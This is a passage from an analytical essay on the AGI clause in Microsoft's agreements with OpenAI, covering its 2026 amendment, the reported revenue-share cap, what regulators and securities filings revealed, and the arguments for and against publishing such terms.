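OpenAI (2026) published the result on 27 April. Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence was no longer exclusive. OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider, though they would normally appear on Azure first. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share, which The Information put at 20% of what Microsoft earned from selling OpenAI's models through Azure. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a revenue share through 2030, at the same percentage as before and up to a total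 cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

The announcement does not use the term AGI or mention the panel. Writers inferred that the clause had ended from the announcement's phrase about technology progress. Willison concluded that the clause was dead "as far as I can tell". In *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*, published in The Verge, Field (2026) argued that technology progress "under any reasonable logic includes AGI" and added that there was now no independent panel. The Decoder also reported that the clause was gone.

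The inference is sound for most of the agreement. Verified AGI would have ended the revenue share, and the payments now run until 2030 or the cap whether or not OpenAI builds AGI. AGI would also have ended Microsoft's exclusive licence and Azure's exclusive hold on the API, and the amendment ended both immediately. But the companies did not mention research IP, which depended on the panel under the October terms, or the compute ceiling on Microsoft's own models. If the October term on research IP is still in force, the panel still has a purpose until the end of 2030. The companies more likely removed that term with the rest, since they described the amendment as a simplification, but they have not confirmed this.

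The size of the cap is also unofficial. The Information reported on 11 May that the cap was $38 billion, citing one person with knowledge of the arrangement, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026). A longer copy of the story, Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue sharing at US$38 billion*, says that Reuters could not immediately verify the figure and that neither company responded immediately.

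At a 20% revenue share, OpenAI would reach a $38 billion cap after $190 billion of revenue. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* gives an estimate that the cap could save OpenAI $97 billion through 2030. Without the cap, OpenAI would pay about $135 billion, which implies revenue of about $675 billion over the period. If that forecast is right, the payments will stop well before 2030.

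Outsiders cannot easily track OpenAI's progress towards the cap. *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*, an August article by 陆 (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Microsoft disclosed $24.1 billion of revenue from its commercial agreements with OpenAI for the year to June 2026. That total combines the revenue share with payments for services such as cloud computing, and analysts were still asking how much came from each. It is also not known whether the cap counts payments that OpenAI made before April.

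OpenAI gained through negotiation much of what it could have gained by declaring AGI. It could license its models to other companies and sell through other clouds, and its payments to Microsoft were capped. It gave up the chance to end those payments early, but it no longer had to persuade a panel that it had achieved AGI. Microsoft lost its exclusivity, but a dispute over the meaning of AGI could no longer cut off its income from OpenAI.

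A later report that suggested another renegotiation almost certainly repeats the April news. On 28 July, Malik (2026) wrote in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, on the Pakistani site ProPakistani, that the companies had revised their partnership "again". Every contract term in the article matches the April announcement: the non-exclusive licence through 2032, the freedom to use other clouds, the end of Microsoft's payments and the cap on OpenAI's. Yicai's history of the partnership, published ten days later, lists no change to the agreement after April.

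### One declaration under four agreements

The table follows a single imaginary event, in which OpenAI's board declares a new model to be AGI, through each version of the agreement.

| Version | Who decides | What Microsoft loses | Could the public have checked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Probably OpenAI's board alone | The new model, but probably not its rights to earlier ones | No. The charter's definition was public, but the contract stayed secret until May 2026 |
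| 2023 | Reports conflict: the board alone, or the board plus a profit test that Microsoft had to accept | The new model, once OpenAI met the conditions; by one account, nothing before 2030 | No. The profit test came out through the press |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares, and the expert panel verifies | Research IP, exclusivity and the revenue share; it keeps released models through 2032 | Only in part. The consequences were public, but the definition, the evidence and the panel's members were not |
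| April 2026 | Nobody needs to, for the licence or the revenue share | Nothing under the published terms; research IP is unclear | There is no AGI test in the published terms to check, and the companies have not confirmed the cap |

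## Should the terms have been public?

On 4 August 2025 more than 100 people, including the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and the actor Stephen Fry, published an open letter asking OpenAI to disclose more about its restructuring. Encode (2025) announced that the organisers were The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, the lead writers of an earlier letter, Not For Private Gain, and EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of Californian nonprofits, charitable funders and unions. Futurism's *Demand and Deliver* quotes the signatories' complaint that OpenAI was negotiating on everyone else's behalf "without allowing us to see the contract". They wanted to know how the restructuring would affect OpenAI's legal commitments to the public.

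"The contract" here means OpenAI's whole bargain with the public, not Microsoft's licence. But the complaint also applies to the AGI clause, which Microsoft was trying to remove that summer in exchange for approving the restructuring.

OpenAI is not known to have answered the letter directly. Fifteen days after the letter, a process server for OpenAI delivered legal papers to Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, according to Briefly's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. The article suggests that OpenAI was retaliating, though the timing alone does not prove it.

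### The argument for publication

The case for publishing the AGI clause starts with OpenAI's nonprofit, a charity whose stated purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Not For Private Gain (2025) cited that purpose in objecting to OpenAI's restructuring. The letter, from legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, described OpenAI's beneficiaries as "the public", as quoted in Fortune. A charity with that purpose arguably owes the public an account of a contract about AGI, even though an ordinary company can keep its contracts private.

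Neither company has publicly replied to this argument, but charity law suggests one possible reply. American charities publish a tax return but not their commercial contracts, and the people a charity is meant to benefit usually have no right to read its agreements. State attorneys general enforce the charity's duties on the public's behalf. On that view, the nonprofit has a duty to publish the agreements only if officials fail to check them properly.

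OpenAI also chose to describe the clause on the public web page that explained how its nonprofit governed the company, so readers had good reason to take it for a safeguard. OpenAI could answer that the clause was just a limit on what it was selling to Microsoft, and its willingness to bargain the clause away supports that. But in that case the web page gave the wrong impression, and publishing the contract would have corrected it.

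Nobody can judge a safeguard without knowing who operates it and under what conditions. Wired's two accounts of the 2023 terms disagreed on whether OpenAI's board could act alone, and anyone able to read the contract could presumably have settled the question in minutes. The 2019 text, which was eventually published, defined AGI in the same vague words as the charter. Even that would have been useful to know in 2019, because people could then have asked what evidence the board would want before it cut off its largest investor.

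The remaining argument is that if billions of dollars depend on a declaration of AGI, OpenAI has a reason to describe its models as closer to AGI, or further from it, than its researchers believe. Musk made a version of this argument when he predicted that a board friendly to Microsoft would keep delaying the declaration. Wired's sources described a similar pressure on OpenAI's unreleased paper about levels of AI.

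Publishing the terms would not have removed OpenAI's incentives, but readers can allow for a bias if they know its direction, which was hard to guess here. Before 2025, OpenAI had a reason to delay declaring AGI if it wanted to keep Microsoft happy, and a reason to declare it sooner if it wanted to sell its best model alone. Under the October 2025 terms, verified AGI would have ended a 20% revenue share with Microsoft, which favoured declaring it sooner. This argument for disclosure would hold even if OpenAI had never been a charity, because customers, investors and governments all act on what it says about its models.

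### The argument for secrecy

The companies have seldom defended the secrecy in public, but when Britain's competition regulator published its decision on the partnership, it deleted passages "at the request of the parties for reasons of commercial confidentiality". Contracts between companies are private by default, and this is reasonable because partners share forecasts, prices and plans more freely when they don't expect competitors to read them. If mission-related terms had to be public, companies might also draft them as vaguely as possible and settle the details in conversation.

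A lawyer for either company could add that publication weakens a company's bargaining position, though neither company is known to have argued this openly. Microsoft and OpenAI both had the text, so the advantage would have gone to third parties. Amazon, for example, could have studied what OpenAI had conceded to Microsoft and asked for the same. That is a real disadvantage, but it comes mostly from disclosing the prices, the revenue share and the length of the licence. Amazon would have gained much less from learning who decided whether a system was AGI.

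The argument that publishing the terms would have exposed technical secrets is similar, and it is also a reconstruction. The compute thresholds in the October 2025 agreement might have shown rivals how large a model OpenAI expected the industry to train next. A full list of the research methods Microsoft could use might have revealed even more. But the definition of AGI in the 2019 contract reveals no technical information.

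An exact public test might also have attracted lawsuits. Musk asked a court to declare GPT-4 AGI even though he had only the charter's definition to rely on. However, contracts commonly bar outsiders from enforcing them. One example is *Equity Commitment* (2026), Amazon's contract to buy additional OpenAI shares. Such a term would not have stopped every suit, but would have made most of them easy to dismiss.

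A last defence is that the public did not need the contract, because the companies published summaries and officials could read the original in confidence. The summaries varied widely in quality. The October 2025 announcement explained in detail what Microsoft would lose after AGI but not how the panel would work, and the February 2026 statement only assured readers that unpublished terms had not changed. A company's summary is less useful on points the company would rather leave open, and readers can't identify those points without the contract.

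### What the regulators saw

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, OpenAI and three other companies to provide information about their AI partnerships. A year later FTC staff published the resulting report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), noting that it did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. According to an FTC press release, the report showed how such deals could lock in AI developers and deprive start-ups of what they need to compete. Thurrott's *FTC Warns on Big Tech Partnerships with AI Startups* describes the published version as "highly redacted" because the original contained private business information. The FTC was studying competition, which it could do without deciding whether the AGI clause would work.

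Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published more about the contract. It spent 15 months examining the partnership and reviewed the companies' submissions and internal documents. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) describes Microsoft's licence as exclusive except for certain intellectual property "carved out including in relation to AGI", to which OpenAI kept exclusive rights. This description supports the view that the clause kept AGI out of the licence rather than cancelling rights Microsoft already had. The CMA also says the 2023 agreement lasts about eight years, ending in 2030, which matches The Information's account of how long Microsoft's access would last.

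According to a footnote in the decision, the 2019 and 2021 agreements gave Microsoft the right to appoint a director to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. OpenAI later said this board would decide when the company had reached AGI. Microsoft never used the right, and the 2023 agreements did not include it. One director could not have outvoted the others, but the investor with the most to lose from a declaration of AGI could have had a vote on it. Anyone judging the clause as a safeguard would have wanted to know that.

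The CMA's published text also shows how much a confidential review can leave out. OpenAI first told the regulator that Microsoft had no material influence over it. In a later submission, it described Microsoft's position on five "critical inputs" and gave examples of Microsoft using them as leverage. The CMA redacted the names of the inputs and OpenAI's description of Microsoft's hold over them. Its summary of the agreements mentions the AGI exception but not who decides whether a system is AGI, or how.

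The CMA had to decide whether Microsoft had gone from influencing OpenAI to controlling it. It concluded that Microsoft had not, which meant it had no power to review the partnership further. Its job did not include judging whether the clause would have kept AGI out of Microsoft's hands, so it was not negligent in leaving that question alone.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who enforce the duties of charities, reviewed the restructuring and obtained real concessions. Not For Private Gain, which had opposed the original plan, wrote in November 2025 that the final version contained "substantial improvements" and that OpenAI could not weaken most of them without risking legal action. Because this assessment came from a critic, it is good evidence that private negotiation with officials can protect the public in some respects. But neither attorney general is known to have published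 the Microsoft agreement or an opinion on its AGI terms.

The evidence only partly supports the claim that official review made publication unnecessary. Several regulators had the power to demand documents, and at least one examined the AGI exception closely enough to describe it. But none is known to have reported on whether the exception would have worked.

### What securities law requires

Companies listed in the United States must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) any material contract made outside the ordinary course of business. They must also file ordinary contracts on which their business substantially depends, such as a licence for essential technology. A company may black out details that are not material and that it treats as private, under Item 601 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rule on exhibits. It does not have to ask the SEC first, though SEC staff can challenge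 the redactions.

The 2019 contract first became public as a trial exhibit, so Microsoft had evidently not put its text on the public record through the SEC. It had a respectable argument for this, because $1 billion was a small investment for a company of its size. Its revenue in the 2024 financial year was about $245 billion, according to the CMA. That argument has since become weaker, because Microsoft's commercial agreements with OpenAI brought in $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, about a tenth of its total revenue two years earlier.

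Microsoft's shareholders got their fullest account of the AGI terms from the company's joint announcement with OpenAI in October 2025. Before then, Microsoft is not known to have explained to them what it would lose if AGI were declared.

Whether a contract is material depends on the company that files it, so a very large company can keep an agreement private even if it would transform a smaller company. The Microsoft agreement matters much more to OpenAI than to Microsoft, but OpenAI has never been listed. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed to go public, as CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported. A confidential filing goes only to the SEC until the company is nearly ready to market its shares. OpenAI is not known to have published the filing since, so outsiders can't see whether it attached the Microsoft agreement.

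Investors also have reasons to want the terms made public. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimates that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft will reach their cap around 2028 and notes that the terms after 2030 are undisclosed. OpenAI has told investors that its close ties to Microsoft are a risk, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a 'Risk Factor' Ahead of Potential IPO*. The coalition EyesOnOpenAI has asked the SEC to make OpenAI disclose all its governance risks. It argued in Fortune (2026) that investors need this disclosure because a charity will ultimately control the company whose shares they buy.

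A public filing could reveal the AGI terms of October 2025 even though the companies have since amended them. A company filing for the first time must generally attach material contracts signed in the previous two years, including ones that have ended. But OpenAI could redact an abandoned test for AGI by arguing that it is no longer material.

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has already gone through this process. It published its registration statement on 26 October 2026 with 33 exhibits, including a chip lease and five financing agreements with Amazon, Google and the chip company Broadcom (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The exhibits show that Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of rent, at 9% interest, rising to 13% for notes issued during a breach.

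They can't learn the price of the chips or the revenue targets that Anthropic must meet to receive some of Google's money, because Anthropic blacked those out. Rijo's list of exhibits also includes no contract for cloud services, although Anthropic has committed at least $276.2 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) takes that total from an amended version of the filing. Anthropic may regard buying computing power as ordinary business, even in such large amounts.

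Anthropic did attach the agreement behind its Long-Term Benefit Trust to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which presents the trust as a way to balance profit against the company's public purpose. The trust has no financial stake in the company and can generally elect a majority of its directors. As OpenAI described it, the AGI clause had a similar purpose, but it was part of a commercial contract. If OpenAI's filing follows the same pattern, the Microsoft agreement could appear with both its prices and the old conditions for AGI removed.

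### Publishing part of the contract

OpenAI and Microsoft could have published how AGI was defined, who applied the definition, by what procedure and with what consequences, and blacked out prices and technical detail. This would have addressed most of the open letter's complaint and avoided most of the drawbacks of full publication, though no advocate is known to have proposed exactly this division.

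Publishing the terms in 2019 would have done the companies almost no harm. OpenAI's charter already defined AGI, and disclosing that the board would decide when it had been reached would have given competitors no advantage. In October 2025 the companies voluntarily published most of what would follow from a declaration of AGI, which suggests that they saw no need to keep it secret. They could also have published how they would choose the panel that verifies the declaration, what standard of proof it would use and how long it would have to decide.

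The reported terms of 2023 are a harder case because the test for AGI was a financial figure. If the companies had revealed only that AGI depended partly on profits, readers would have learned something surprising but could not have judged whether OpenAI might meet the test next year or in twenty years. The $100 billion threshold was part of the definition and should have been public, even though it also revealed something about what investors had been promised. Keeping the compute thresholds of October 2025 secret would have done less harm, since they limited Microsoft's own models and did not help decide whether OpenAI had built AGI.

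Amazon's investment in OpenAI is a useful test of disclosure because Amazon published part of the contract. In February 2026, The Information's *Amazon's $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* reported that some of the money might depend on OpenAI's reaching AGI or going public. Amazon would pay $15 billion at once and $35 billion later, according to the Reuters summary in The Standard's *Amazon's US$50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI*. The sources were unnamed, and the companies were still negotiating.

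Amazon announced the deal on 27 February. Its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), the SEC form for important events, disclosed that Amazon could buy the remaining $35 billion of shares whenever it liked, but would have to buy them if OpenAI went public or met "specified milestones". Amazon attached the share agreement but only mentioned the related cloud and collaboration contracts, even though ending the collaboration contract would also end the obligation to invest.

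Under the Amazon agreement, OpenAI must notify Amazon within two business days of a "Mandatory Funding Event", and Amazon must pay within five business days of receiving the notice. The obligation expires at the end of 2028, and disputes go to a Delaware court without a jury. But the definition of a Mandatory Funding Event is blacked out. Amazon also removed the definition of a "Specified Event", an event that could release it from paying.

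Amazon labelled the missing text "not material". That may be defensible for a company worth $2.8 trillion, especially since it could choose to pay early. But the $35 billion was almost a third of OpenAI's $110 billion funding round, and with the missing definition the public could tell whether OpenAI stood to receive that money by declaring that it had built AGI.

When asked on the day of the announcement whether the new deals had AGI terms, Altman seemed to deny it. He replied that OpenAI was not doing deals that "stop when AGI gets reached", according to the transcript in CNBC's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Speak* (2026). GeekWire took this as a sign that Amazon's deal had no AGI clause. But Altman's answer covered only deals that end when AGI is reached, not payments that fall due at that point.

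PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* reported that Amazon had paid in full by 31 July. After the first $15 billion, Amazon invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter and $21.3 billion after 30 June, without explaining why. The milestone would have obliged Amazon to buy all the remaining shares at once, so the $13.7 billion was probably voluntary. A stock listing does not explain the last payment, because the contract required Amazon to pay on that basis only after OpenAI had published its registration statement. Either Amazon chose to pay early, which is more likely because it had already begun to, or OpenAI met a milestone whose terms are not public.

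Amazon's redactions were almost the opposite of what partial disclosure would require. It published the sum, the deadlines and the court, but withheld the triggering event. If that event was a revenue target, OpenAI had a fair reason to hide the figure from competitors, as Anthropic did with Google's targets, but Amazon could still have disclosed that the milestone was about revenue. If the milestone was AGI, the companies could have published the definition and who would decide whether it had been achieved, without revealing any prices.
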